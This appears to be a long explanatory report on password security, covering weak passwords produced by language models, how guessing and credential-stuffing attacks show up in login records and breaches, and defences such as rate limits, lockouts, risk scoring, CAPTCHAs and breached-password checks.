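For *Vibe Password Generation*, the AI security company Irregular asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times in separate conversations. The model gave only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. Passwords from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash were less repetitive but still followed patterns. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's began with the same letter.

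Irregular estimated the strength of the passwords from their entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. If the possible values of a character have probabilities p, its entropy is

H = −Σ p × log2(p)

A character chosen at random from a set of 70 has 6.13 bits of entropy, so a random 16-character password has about 98 bits. The researchers estimated that Claude's 16-character passwords had 27 bits. For a 20-character password from GPT-5.2, they used the probabilities the model assigned to each character and estimated about 20 bits. A random password of that length would have more than 120. Twenty bits corresponds to about a million possibilities, which an attacker could try almost instantly against fast hashes.

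These estimates are rough. Fifty passwords are too few to reveal every character a model might use, which makes the passwords look weaker than they are, although adding up the entropy of each position as if the positions were independent has the opposite effect. Bonneau showed that entropy is also a poor guide to how quickly an attacker succeeds, because it averages over all possible passwords, while an attacker tries the most likely ones first. In the Claude test, the most common password made up 36% of the total. An attacker who knew that a password had come from that model in that way would have a 36% chance of getting it on the first guess (λ1), whatever the entropy.

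An attacker spraying a public website would not know this. If one user in a thousand had taken a password from that model, its most common password would belong to 0.036% of accounts, about a third of the share that used the third most common password at Yahoo. The risk is greater where many passwords come from the same model, as in software written by coding agents. Irregular found that these agents sometimes make up a database password or key instead of running a proper random generator, and that small changes in the wording of a request can determine which they do. The developer may never notice. When the researchers searched public code for fragments typical of particular models, they found dozens of examples, some in setup instructions that other people might copy.

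Ordinary checks are unlikely to catch such a password. Strength meters rate it as excellent because they judge it on its own and don't account for the model giving much the same answer to everyone. A breached-password check will pass it unless the same string has already leaked. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) scored passwords from six older chatbots partly on their mix of characters, and Claude 2.1 came first with 0.82. These scores call for similar caution, because a varied mix of characters is no protection if the chatbot keeps repeating itself.

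Raising a model's randomness setting doesn't solve the problem. When Irregular set Claude's to the maximum, Claude still produced its most common password in two of ten tries. The company advises people to use a password manager, and developers to replace any password that a model may have written.

A language model can still help make a strong password if something else supplies or measures the randomness. In *LLM-Generated Passphrases That Are Secure and Easy to Remember*, Li, Geiping and colleagues (2025) had models write passphrases, which are passwords made of several words. They calculated the entropy from the probabilities of the words and adjusted how the model chose its words until the entropy was high enough.

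## What attacks look like in login records and in known breaches

Login records show what attackers try on live services, while tests on leaked files measure how often a guess would be right. Credential stuffing, password spraying and brute-force attacks are harder to tell apart in login records than their definitions suggest.

### The traces each attack leaves

A login record typically contains the time, the username, the outcome and the IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection used. Simple brute force is easy to recognise because it produces a long run of failures on one account. Password spraying and credential stuffing may leave only one or two failures on each account, so a defender has to count how many usernames were tried from each address. A household might log in to a handful of accounts at one site, but 5,000 usernames tried from one address are almost certainly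 the work of a program.

An analyst could tell spraying from stuffing by the submitted passwords, but sites rarely record them, because a rejected password may be the correct one with a typo or the owner's password for another site.

A large share of login attempts on nonexistent accounts suggests that someone is working through a list leaked from elsewhere, because such a list includes many people who never joined the site under attack. A small share doesn't rule this out, since some attackers remove the irrelevant names first.

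Attackers who want to avoid notice send their attempts slowly, through many IP addresses, or both. Microsoft distinguishes two patterns in its own records. When a username appears only once, someone is usually trying leaked username and password pairs. When the same username appears on several days or from several IP addresses, with different passwords, someone is usually guessing slowly enough to avoid a lockout.

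### Login traffic at two universities

Few outsiders have studied real login traffic, because the passwords in it are sensitive. In *Gossamer*, Bohuk, Islam and colleagues (2022) presented a system for studying this traffic safely, which they ran at two large American universities. The system received a copy of each login request and recorded facts about the password, such as whether it was weak, whether it had leaked and how much it differed from earlier attempts. It encrypted the passwords themselves and stored them for no more than 24 hours.

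The researchers also encrypted usernames so that the same name always produced the same code. This let them count the attempts on an account without knowing whose it was. The universities' security staff held the key and could warn the owner.

Even a record of a password's strength can help a thief guess the password if the record is stolen. In *The Sticky Problem of Measuring Passwords*, Bohuk, Islam and colleagues (2022) simulated an attacker who had both the records and a list of common passwords. A five-level strength score would have raised the attacker's chance of guessing a password by 20%, so the researchers switched to a two-level score, which sped up the attack by less than 2%.

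The system recorded 10 million login requests over seven months at the first university, where it covered only the main web login, and 24 million over three months at the second. Recording at the first university ended when a very large attack from many addresses overloaded the login servers and engineers had to remove all nonessential services, including the recording system. At the same university, 30% of failed logins were mistyped versions of the correct password, which defenders have to distinguish from attacks.

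This first analysis found only three attacks, all obvious from their volume. In *Araña* (Islam, Bohuk and colleagues, 2023), the team searched the same data for quieter ones. They first tried to train a program on addresses that had contacted accounts later reported as compromised. The program was useless because about seven of every eight logins it flagged were false alarms by the study's own rough labels. The universities' reports named the accounts but not the logins that had compromised them, so the program had poor examples to learn from.

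Their second method needed no examples. They grouped login attempts by address and day, and kept the groups with at least several attempts and a failure rate of roughly 80% or more. They then removed groups with harmless causes. At the second university, more than a third of the suspicious groups came from email programs and similar clients that kept resending an outdated password. Finally, software clustered the remaining groups by similarity in features such as timing, network, and the shares of valid usernames and leaked passwords, and the researchers inspected the most striking clusters by hand.

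They identified 29 clusters as attacks, nine at the first university and 20 at the second. Five of them, all from the second university, show how much the traces vary:

| Attack | Active for | Addresses | Requests | Usernames tried | Passwords per username | Usernames that existed | Accounts opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow stuffing from one address | 15 days | 1 | 13,289 | 8,192 | 1.02 | 63% | 501 |
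| Stuffing spread over many addresses | 23 hours | 843 | 10,535 | 7,771 | 1.01 | 48% | 258 |
| One password per username, from one address | 23 hours | 1 | 5,103 | 5,076 | 1.00 | 80% | 777 |
| Fast flood with an unsorted list | 10 minutes | 663 | 33,304 | 27,488 | 1.00 | 1% | 0 |
| Brute force spread over many addresses | 13 hours | 73 | 1,878 | 75 | 25 | 96% | 1 |

"Opened" here means that the attacker submitted a correct password, whether or not a second factor then stopped the login.

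The most conspicuous attack in the table sent 33,304 requests in ten minutes, but almost none of them named a real account, and it did no damage. The slow attack sent about one request a minute on 15 days spread over two months, and got into 501 accounts. If 63% of its 8,192 usernames existed, it had the right password for roughly one real account in ten, somewhat more than the 6.9% that Thomas and colleagues found at Google.

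In the attack from 843 addresses, each address sent only about 12 requests, which a busy office could also produce. An alarm based on requests per address would miss the attack unless its threshold was so low that it also went off for ordinary users. Both universities temporarily locked accounts after too many failures, but Islam and colleagues found no attack that tried any one account fast enough to trigger a lock. They couldn't tell whether the attackers had adapted to the limit or would have stayed below it anyway.

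Brute force had little success. The attack in the table seems to have been half of a larger one that tried about 25 passwords, most of them very common, on each of 127 accounts. The larger attack made 3,174 requests and got into two accounts. Both universities had rules meant to keep people from choosing common passwords, which probably explains part of the poor result.

None of the 29 clusters fits the strict definition of password spraying, because the attacks on many accounts rarely used weak passwords and the attacks with common passwords concentrated on a few accounts. The universities may still have been sprayed, since an address that tried only three or four accounts a day would have fallen below the researchers' threshold. The researchers chose strict thresholds because they preferred missing attacks to raising false alarms, so the 29 clusters are a lower bound.

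The nine attacks at the first university tried nearly 60,000 usernames, counting a name once for each attack that tried it, and opened 41 accounts. The attacks at the second university opened 1,116. Attackers got into most of these through an old email login that did not limit attempts and could not require a second factor. The first university's system did not record logins through services like this, so attackers may have used them there too.

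Staff at the first university had already spotted 37 of the 41 accounts. At the second, they had spotted only six of the 1,116 according to the study's totals, but its text gives the number as 163 of the 501 accounts in the slow attack. Even if the higher figure is right, they missed two-thirds of the accounts in that attack. When the researchers reported the first 823 accounts, staff confirmed that 373 were compromised. They thought the other 450 probably were too, but no longer had the records to check. A site that deletes its login records quickly may never find out how many of its accounts were compromised.

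### What Microsoft's counts measure

Microsoft handles logins for many organisations, so its figures cover far more traffic than those from two universities. According to its 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, password spraying and brute force accounted for more than 97% of identity attacks (attacks on accounts or on the systems that check logins) between April and June 2025. Malware that steals session tokens came next, with 2.4%.

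Microsoft uses "password spraying" broadly in these figures, and its chapter on spraying also covers credential stuffing. The 97% is therefore best read as the share of attacks that try passwords of any kind. *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, Microsoft's announcement of the report, calls them "password attacks". The broad meaning may also explain why Microsoft reports so much spraying while the university study found none.

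The figure counts attempts, most of which fail. Trying a million passwords adds a great deal to the count even if none of them works, while a break-in with a stolen session token may add very little, because the token often works the first time.

A chart in Microsoft's 2025 report attributes 11% of the intrusions the company investigated to attackers who began with a valid account, down from 14% a year earlier, but the report's text gives 17%. Both figures include passwords that attackers phished or bought, so guessing and stuffing must account for a smaller share. Investigators could not establish how the attacker got in for 20% of cases. Even if all of those began with a password, the total would be well below half, contrary to the claim in Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* that most breaches begin with stolen or guessed passwords.

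Microsoft says that identity attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and suggests that attackers' use of AI to write convincing lures may be part of the reason. But password attacks don't need lures. If there were 100 identity attacks before the rise, there were 132 after it. If 97% of those 132 were password attacks, that makes 128, so at least 28 of the 32 additional attacks were password attacks. Better lures can therefore explain only a small part of the increase, provided that the 32% and 97% figures cover the same kinds of attack.

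Microsoft also reports that more than 50,000 networks carry login traffic to its services each day, and that 20 of them account for over 80% of malicious spraying. Blocking all 20 could stop legitimate logins too, because attackers often rent cloud computers, and a large cloud provider's network also carries plenty of ordinary traffic. The slow attack that broke into 501 university accounts came from an address belonging to Microsoft. It makes sense to watch such networks more closely, and Microsoft recommends blocking those that repeatedly send failed logins. Blocking an individual address for long is less useful, because attackers soon move on to others.

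In May 2025 Microsoft checked the usernames that password sprayers had targeted against Have I Been Pwned, a public database of leaks, and found 85% of them there. This is consistent with attackers taking their targets from leaks but doesn't establish it, because the database also contains many email addresses that nobody has attacked. Interpreting the 85% would require knowing what share of ordinary accounts is in the database.

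Microsoft also analysed a spraying attack on 12.2 million accounts. Before it blocked the attackers, 45% of their login attempts combined a real username with a wrong password. Another 1.5% had the correct password and failed only because the account required a second factor. If these are shares of accounts rather than of login attempts, the attackers knew the passwords of about 183,000 accounts that they could not enter. The 1.5% excludes the most serious cases, in which the correct password was enough to log in. Microsoft says the figure is low because few of the accounts used a second factor.

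Research and academic organisations received 52% of the spraying attempts that Microsoft observed. Microsoft blames this on decentralised IT departments, constant turnover of users and patchy use of second factors, all of which match the problems at the second university. The sector also accounted for 39% of identity compromises, but these include compromises by other methods, so the two percentages don't give a success rate for spraying. Universities also have unusually many accounts, which raises both percentages.

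The volume of suspicious activity may have stopped growing. The 2026 edition of the report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, gives an average of about 31 million identity risk detections a day, down from 38 million in the previous edition. Microsoft includes every kind of account risk in this figure, and a change in its detection software could affect it as much as a change in attackers' behaviour. The drop is therefore weak evidence about password attacks in particular, but it doesn't suggest a surge.

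### Three break-ins

The number of accounts an attacker opens can be a poor guide to the harm. At the genetic testing company 23andMe, an attacker used credential stuffing to open about 14,000 accounts, or 0.1% of the total, by the company's own count. Because customers could choose to share details with genetic relatives, the attacker could use those accounts to collect information on about 6.9 million people. Strong passwords would not have protected most of them, since their data was exposed through their relatives' accounts.

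The UK's Information Commissioner's Office and Canada's privacy commissioner jointly investigated the breach and published their findings in June 2025. The attack began in April 2023 and came in waves, the first heavy one in May and another in September. The company looked into some unauthorised activity in July, and in August it dismissed a claim of data theft as a hoax. It began a full investigation only in October, after an employee saw the data advertised for sale on Reddit.

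The regulators faulted 23andMe for not requiring a second factor, for weak password rules and for its slow response. The British office fined it £2.31 million. The Canadian commissioner had no power to impose a fine. In the United States, the company agreed in 2024 to pay $30 million to settle lawsuits over the breach. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

In late November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, and that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into Microsoft by password spraying. The group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second factor. It then took over an old test application that still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems and used it to read staff email.

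The company detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later. It described the affected mailboxes only as "a very small percentage" of corporate accounts, but they included those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Some of the emails contained passwords and other secrets shared with customers. In April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered affected federal agencies to examine the stolen messages and reset any exposed credentials.

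Microsoft's account of the attack describes the same evasion that appears in the university records. The attackers tried few passwords on few accounts, and sent the attempts through home internet connections to resemble ordinary users. Counting failed logins would have revealed very little. With a second factor on the test account, the guessed password alone would not have been enough to log in. Deleting the account, which nobody needed for daily work, would also have made the password useless. The loss would have been minor without the old application's permissions.

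In the most recent case, in spring 2025, attackers used stolen passwords against several Australian pension funds, in what appears to have been credential stuffing. AustralianSuper, the country's largest fund, noticed a spike in suspicious activity on its website and app, and said the attackers might have logged in with the passwords of up to 600 members. It locked the accounts, but four members lost a total of about A$500,000. That June the financial regulator, APRA, told pension funds to review their login controls, particularly their use of multifactor authentication.

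## Limits on login attempts and the detection of automated logins

A login service can refuse a suspicious attempt, slow it down or ask for more proof of identity, but it first has to detect that the attempt is suspicious. Most controls count failed logins on an account, from an IP address or across the whole site. Risk scoring compares each login with the account owner's past logins. Sites usually combine several of these controls because each one misses some attacks.

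| Control | What it counts | What happens at the limit | Attacks it hinders most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per account | Failures on one account | The site stops accepting guesses or applies one of the measures below | Brute force | Stuffing usually needs only one attempt per account |
| Cap per address or network | Failures, or usernames tried, from one source | The site slows or blocks the source | Spraying and stuffing from a few addresses | Attackers use many addresses, and innocent people share them |
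| Growing delay | Successive failures on one account | Each new attempt has to wait longer | Brute force | An attacker who tries each account once never has to wait |
| Lockout | Failures on one account | The site refuses even the correct password | Brute force | Outsiders can lock the owner out |
| Site-wide alarm | Failures across all accounts and addresses | Staff investigate or tighten the other limits | Large spraying and stuffing attacks | A slow attack is lost in ordinary traffic |
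| Risk scoring | Differences from the owner's usual logins | The site asks for more proof or refuses the login | Any attack that has found the right password | Attackers can imitate the owner, and owners change their habits |

### Caps per account

A cap of k attempts per account limits an attacker who has no personal information about users to compromising a share λk of accounts, those that use the k most common passwords. At Yahoo, that share would have been about 1.8% with a cap of ten. *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale* (Herley and Schechter, 2019) puts the share at around 5% for a list of about 100 passwords.

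The same cap barely affects credential stuffing. At the imaginary shop, all 20,000 reused passwords would work on the first attempt, so even a cap of one failure would stop none of them. A cap helps only when the list has several old passwords for the same person and the correct one comes after the cap is reached.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most 100 consecutive failed logins on an account with the same authenticator, NIST's term for a password or other means of proving identity. The site must then disable the authenticator, and the owner has to link it to the account again before using it. Agencies may choose a lower limit. A successful login should reset the count, so the rule doesn't limit the total number of guesses over the life of an account.

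NIST says it chose a limit of 100 attempts to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account, and gives six-digit codes as an example. A hundred guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If 100 common passwords cover 5% of accounts, the same limit gives a password guesser a chance 500 times as high. NIST's separate requirement to block common passwords is therefore needed to lower that chance. Blocking them helps much less against targeted guessing. Zou and colleagues' system guessed the passwords of up to 31.6% of ordinary users within the 100 attempts that NIST allows.

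The period a cap covers matters as much as the number of failures it allows. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, a requirement in version 4 of its application security standard, allows up to 100 failures an hour on each account. An attacker could make 1,000 guesses in ten hours at that rate, enough to get into the accounts of 8% of English-speaking Yahoo users. NIST's rule would have the site disable the password after the first 100 failures, unless the owner logged in and reset the count.

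Many sites do not limit login attempts. Georgia Tech's *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* (2023) reports that only about 25–30% of 18,000 sites did so. This fits a 2018 study, cited by Herley and Schechter, in which 131 of 182 sites had no limit or one that was easy to evade. *Pass2Edit* gives a much higher figure, 65%, perhaps because it covers only top sites, while the Georgia Tech researchers drew theirs from a list of a million. The Georgia Tech researchers also tested from outside with their own accounts, so they may have missed limits that take effect only after a longer run of failures.

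### Caps per address or network

A cap per address can stop an attack that tries each account only once, which a cap per account would miss.

It is difficult to choose a rule for when to block an IP address. Herley and Schechter give the examples of blocking an address after ten consecutive failures and blocking it when fewer than half of its last 100 attempts succeed. They argue that even someone with the site's full login records could not tell which rule works better without knowing how many addresses the attackers have and whether ordinary users share them. They also recommend counting only different wrong passwords, because an email program with an outdated password may keep sending it.

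Limits on login attempts per IP address fail when the attacker has many addresses. In one of the university attacks, 843 addresses sent about 12 requests each. Islam and colleagues concluded that looking for high volumes of requests from one address or against one username is ineffective against many attacks already in use. Limits on whole networks are harder to avoid, and 20 networks carry most of the malicious spraying that Microsoft observes. However, they also affect many more legitimate users.

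A site can also consider which passwords an IP address tries. *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2020) describes an earlier system, StopGuessing, which tracks how often each wrong password appears in failed logins across the site. An address that submits many frequently guessed passwords builds up a high score, while an office where many people mistype their passwords does not. Once the score passes a threshold, the system rejects every login from that address as if the password were wrong, even if it is correct. The attacker then can't tell which guesses were right, but an honest user at the same address may not understand why their password fails.

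Many users share an IP address because internet providers often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. They do this because the older addressing system, which much of the internet still uses, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, found that sites using Cloudflare rate limited these shared addresses three times as often as others, even though the shared addresses sent no more automated traffic. Cloudflare attributed a median of 4.8% of requests from shared addresses to bots, or automated programs, against 4.7% for the rest. The mean was lower for shared addresses, at 7% against 13.1%.

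These figures cover all web traffic, not just logins, but a login cap based on addresses has the same problem. It is worst in Africa and parts of Asia, where providers have few addresses for their many customers. Cloudflare has trained software to recognise shared addresses, which would let a site set a higher limit for them.

### Growing delays

A site can impose a longer wait after each failed login instead of refusing further attempts. NIST suggests waits that rise from 30 seconds up to an hour as the account approaches its limit on failed attempts. If the wait doubled after each failure until it reached an hour, 100 guesses would take almost four days. An account owner who mistyped the password twice would wait a minute and a half in total.

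A fixed delay between guesses is much weaker. Herley and Schechter cite a 1985 US Department of Defense report that recommended accepting between one guess a second and one a minute. Even the slower rate allows more than 500,000 guesses a year on one account.

Delays of either kind slow brute-force attacks but have little effect on spraying or stuffing, because the attacker has already moved on to the next account. They also let outsiders mildly inconvenience an account's owner, who has to wait after someone else's failed logins.

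### Lockout

Lockout is stricter than a delay because the site refuses even the correct password for a set time or until someone unlocks the account. The best-known rule locks an account after three failed attempts. Herley and Schechter cite a study of logins at a large university, which found that raising the limit to ten would considerably reduce unnecessary lockouts while letting hardly any more attacks through.

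In simulations by Blocki and Zhang, attackers got into 1% of accounts when the limit was ten login attempts. With a limit of three, 4% of accounts that nobody was attacking were locked. With the researchers' own system, DALock, attackers got into 0.05% of accounts, and 0.08% were locked unnecessarily.

DALock keeps a second total beside the number of failures. For each wrong password w, it adds the estimated share of users who have that password:

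Ψ = Σ p(w)

DALock locks an account when Ψ, the combined popularity of the wrong passwords tried on it, passes a threshold. At the company in the earlier example, the two most common passwords belonged to 0.8% and 0.4% of accounts. With a threshold of 1%, an attacker who tried both without success would reach 1.2% and lock the account. An owner trying variations on a half-remembered, unusual password would add almost nothing to Ψ and could keep trying. The system needs a table of password popularity, which could help someone who stole it, so Blocki and Zhang add random noise to the table. Their results depend on how realistically they simulated people's mistakes, and DALock doesn't stop an attacker who logs in with a correct leaked password on the first try.

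Any lockout also lets someone who knows a username shut out the account's owner by entering wrong passwords. Liu, Squires and colleagues, in *Account Lockouts*, studied 2,066 organisations and found that about 58% of the universities and 77% of the companies had a public login service that exposed them to this attack. A second factor doesn't prevent it, because wrong passwords alone trigger the lock. The damage is greater where one login opens many services, as it does at most large employers. Liu and colleagues propose separate pools of login attempts, so that a stranger's failures don't use up the owner's attempts.

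CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, which reproduces another NIST requirement, explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary because of this risk. NIST's limit of 100 failures has a harsher result, since the password stays disabled until the owner links it to the account again, but an outsider has to cause many more failures to trigger it. NIST lists growing delays, bot-detection challenges and risk-based checks as ways to make such a lockout less likely. Some organisations allow far fewer failures. *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020) asks ARIN, which allocates internet addresses in much of North America, to follow NIST's advice and stop locking accounts after five failures.

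### Site-wide alarms

An attack that sends only a few attempts to each account, from many addresses, can stay below all of these limits. It still adds to the site's total number of failed logins, and a large enough attack will raise that total noticeably.

The second university in the study by Islam and colleagues shows how large an attack has to be to set off an alarm on total traffic. Its systems received 24 million login requests in three months, or about 1,850 every ten minutes. The fast flood, which got into no accounts, sent 33,304 requests in ten minutes. That was 18 times the average, so any such alarm should have gone off. The slow stuffing attack got into 501 accounts, but it averaged only about 890 requests on each day it was active, or 0.3% of the daily total, and the alarm would have missed it.

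Herley and Schechter developed a more precise way to use the totals. They assume that attackers' attempts rarely succeed and that legitimate users' behaviour changes slowly, so the size of an attack can be estimated from the extra failures. In a simplified example, a site normally has one failure for every nine successes. One day it records 90,000 successes and 60,000 failures. At the normal rate, legitimate users would account for about 10,000 of the failures, so the other 50,000 probably came from attackers. The site can repeat the calculation for each country or type of browser to find where the attack is concentrated. The parts of the traffic with no attack then show what normal logins look like.

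Knowing the share of malicious traffic helps a site interpret everything else it observes:

odds of an attack = (how common the evidence is in attacks ÷ how common it is in legitimate logins) × (malicious attempts ÷ legitimate attempts)

Herley and Schechter give the example of a failed login with one of the 100 most common passwords. Suppose 95% of malicious attempts and 0.5% of legitimate ones fail this way. If half of all attempts are malicious, the odds are 190 to 1 that such a failure came from an attacker. If only 1% are malicious, the odds fall to about 2 to 1, and about a third of the attempts a site blocked on this basis would be legitimate.

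Both situations can occur at the same site at different times, because attacks start and stop. Herley and Schechter cite the internet company Akamai, which classed 43% of the logins it handled in November 2017 as password guessing. A fixed limit has to suit both days with few attacks and days with many, whereas a site that estimates the level of attack can tighten its limits while the attack lasts.

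### Risk scoring

Risk scoring, or risk-based login, is the most effective of these controls against credential stuffing because it can stop a login even when the password is correct. The site compares details such as the IP address, country and browser with those of the owner's previous logins, and asks for further proof, such as a code sent by email, only when the combination looks unusual.

Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published the first public evaluation of such a system, using data from the professional network LinkedIn. In its basic form, the score for details x1 to xn is

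score = p(x1) / p(x1 given user) × … × p(xn) / p(xn given user) × p(user given attack) / p(user given legitimate)

Every fraction except the last compares how common a detail is among all logins with how common it is among this user's logins. The last compares how likely the account is to be attacked with how often its owner logs in.

Suppose Amira always uses a browser that appears in 20% of all logins and a network that appears in 1%. Her own login scores 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002, before the last fraction is included. Now suppose someone else logs in to her account with the same browser, from an equally common network that she has never used. The system can't divide by zero, so it has to give the new network a small probability for her. If that is 0.1%, the fraction for the network is 0.01 / 0.001, or 10, and the login scores 0.2 × 10, or 2, a thousand times her own score.

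The researchers tested a refined version on about 300,000 legitimate logins from 2015, one real attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and accounts that LinkedIn's staff had confirmed were compromised. With the threshold set so that 10% of legitimate logins triggered a check, the system caught 95% of the botnet's attempts and 77% of the other takeovers, or 89% overall.

A much simpler rule, to question any login from a country new to the account, would have caught 99% of the botnet's attempts and flagged only 3.7% of legitimate logins. But it would have caught just 6.7% of the other takeovers. The comparison is slightly biased against the simple rule, because those attackers had already got past LinkedIn's existing defences, which included a check on the country.

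A false-alarm rate of 10% is high. If a site has a million legitimate logins and 1,000 attempted takeovers with correct passwords, the system runs an extra check on 100,000 owners to catch 890 attackers. Fewer than one in 100 of the people it checks is an attacker. This is tolerable only because most owners can pass the check. Locking them out instead would be unacceptable.

Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested the same type of system on 3.3 million customers of the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor. They replayed a year of logins and simulated attackers who all had the correct password but knew different amounts about the victim. The table shows how often the system would have asked a typical customer with 12 previous logins for further proof:

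| Share of attackers stopped | Attacker anywhere in the world | Attacker appearing to be in the victim's country | Attacker who also imitates the victim's likely location and browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | Every 4 logins | Every 3 | Every 2.4 |
| 99% | Every 6 | Every 4 | Every 4 |
| 98% | Every 12 | Every 6 | Every 6 |
| 90% | Never | Every 12 | Every 12 |

These results are good, but they overstate how well the system works for customers who log in rarely. The system needs a history of logins to compare with, and the average customer logged in only about four times during the study. For a customer with four previous logins, stopping 99% of attackers who appeared to be in the same country meant a check at every second login. People who logged in weekly or less often faced a check almost every time.

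The simulated attackers were also easier to stop than the real ones who had succeeded. Telenor's security staff had identified 87 actual takeovers. The system would have caught 78% of them by checking customers once every six logins, but to catch 90% it would have had to check them at every login. Freeman and colleagues found a similar weakness in their system, which caught 74% of simulated attackers who copied the victim's browser and country, but only 19% when it could not use LinkedIn's ratings of how suspicious each address was.

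Most attackers in the Telenor data from 2020 and 2021 made little effort to look like ordinary users. About 97% of the attacks that the researchers identified came from outside the victim's country. The share may be lower for careful attackers today. The group that broke into Microsoft in 2023, for example, used home internet connections to look like ordinary users.

Large sites reveal little about their systems, so researchers have to test them from outside. Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, tested Google, Amazon and Facebook and found that several of their test cases rarely triggered a check. At Google, the response also varied with how they had created the account. Customers therefore can't assume that a suspicious login will trigger a check, even at a site with risk scoring.

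Each site also sees only its own part of a stuffing attack. If someone tries Carla's leaked password at ten shops, each shop records a single login. Wang and Reiter (2019), in *Detecting Stuffing of a User's Credentials at Her Own Accounts*, designed a way for sites to compare suspicious logins without revealing passwords to one another. They calculated that even a modest installation could handle the combined logins of American airlines, hotels, retailers and consumer banks. They estimated the method's accuracy with a mathematical model, not a trial on live sites.

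### CAPTCHAs and what sites use instead

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the pictures that contain a bus. Sites often show one after a few failed logins, which slows an automated attack without locking anyone out. Attackers can still get past CAPTCHAs by paying people to solve them.

Language models that can interpret images have weakened CAPTCHAs further. *MCA-Bench* (2025), a collection of 20 kinds of CAPTCHA for testing such models, notes that many types once considered secure are now vulnerable. *COGNITION* (2025) reports that models reliably solve image-recognition puzzles at about the speed and cost of a human solver, but have much more difficulty with puzzles that require precise positioning or several steps of spatial reasoning. Those tests are a year old, and models have improved a great deal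 since, so the harder puzzles probably offer less protection now. Making puzzles even harder is a limited solution, because people have to solve them too.

A CAPTCHA that a model can solve may still raise the cost of an attack. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per solution, a million attempts would cost $1,000, or 50 cents for each of the 2,000 accounts opened in the earlier example. That might deter an attacker who sells accounts for pennies, but not one who is after pension savings.

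NIST's wording has moved away from CAPTCHA puzzles. The 2020 ARIN request lists completing a CAPTCHA among NIST's suggested measures, while NIST's 2025 text refers to a "bot detection and mitigation challenge", which need not be a puzzle.

One alternative to testing users is to assess the request itself. Cloudflare uses machine learning to score every web request for how likely it is to come from a bot, and lets site owners decide how to handle low or high scores. Most people never see a test. Reliable training data is hard to get, because even an expert often can't tell from the record of a login whether it came from a person or a program. Herley and Schechter point out that this also makes it hard to measure how often such a system is wrong, and that attackers can change their traffic once a system can recognise it.

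Another option is to have the user's device do a small calculation before each attempt. This takes no effort from the user and doesn't depend on what models can read. But if the calculation takes one second, a million attempts need only about 280 hours of computing, which is little for an attacker with many hijacked machines. Liu and colleagues add that some older programs can't handle CAPTCHAs or these calculations. If a site keeps a separate login for those programs, as the second university did for email, that login has neither protection.

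Bot detection also misses an attacker who types in a stolen password by hand. Freeman and colleagues note that a code sent to the owner's phone or email works against people as well as programs, unless the attacker also controls that phone or email account.

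## Checking passwords against known leaks

A breached-password check compares a user's password with a collection of leaked ones, so that the site can reject a match or make the owner replace it before an attacker tries it. This helps against credential stuffing, which limits on login attempts do little to stop.

A site can keep its own copy of the leaked passwords, but it has to keep that copy up to date. Many sites, browsers and password managers instead ask an outside service, which should not learn the passwords it checks. Sending the password itself would expose it to the service and to anyone who broke into the service. Sending an ordinary hash is not much better, because both sides have to compute the same hash from the same password. That rules out a secret salt, so the service could recognise any common password from its hash.

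### The Have I Been Pwned range query

Have I Been Pwned, the public database of leaks run by Troy Hunt, has a separate collection called Pwned Passwords, which holds passwords without usernames. Sites can search it with a range query, a method that Cloudflare's *Validating Leaked Passwords with k-Anonymity* presents as a way to check a password without disclosing its complete hash. It has four steps:

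1. The site or browser hashes the password with SHA-1, a fast hash function whose output is 40 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f).
2. It sends the service only the first five characters.
3. The service returns the other 35 characters of every hash in its collection that begins with those five, along with the number of times each password has turned up in leaks.
4. The site or browser looks for the rest of its own hash in the reply. If it is there, the password has leaked.

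Hunt, in *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity*, gives the example of "P@ssw0rd", whose hash begins with 21BD1. The service replied with 788 endings. One of them completed the hash and showed that the password had appeared 83,129 times. The service could not tell which of the 788 the site was looking for, or whether the site was checking a different password that had never leaked.

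Hunt chose five hexadecimal characters as a compromise between download size and privacy. Five characters divide the collection into 16^5, or 1,048,576, groups, so a billion leaked hashes average about 950 per group. With four characters, each reply would contain about 15,000 endings and take longer to download, while with six it would contain about 60 and narrow down the password much further.

SHA-1 is too fast to be a good choice for storing passwords, so some people object to its use here. Hunt replies that these passwords are already public and that the hash only has to divide them into groups of similar size and hide stray personal details, such as addresses, that badly formatted leaks sometimes contain. This is reasonable, but it means the range query protects the person asking, not the leaked passwords, which anyone can download in hashed form.

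An eavesdropper can see the length of an encrypted reply without being able to read it, and the length varies because the groups differ in size. In 2020 the service began adding extra entries to replies to disguise their length, as Hunt's *Enhancing pwned passwords privacy with padding* describes.

The collection has no usernames, so a match doesn't mean that the person's own login has leaked. A match is still a good reason to reject a new password.

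### Checking the username and password together

Google built a check that flags a password only if it has leaked with the same username. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it searches more than four billion leaked username-password pairs. The protocol has to hide the user's login from Google, and it has to hide the leaked logins from the user because the collection would be valuable to an attacker.

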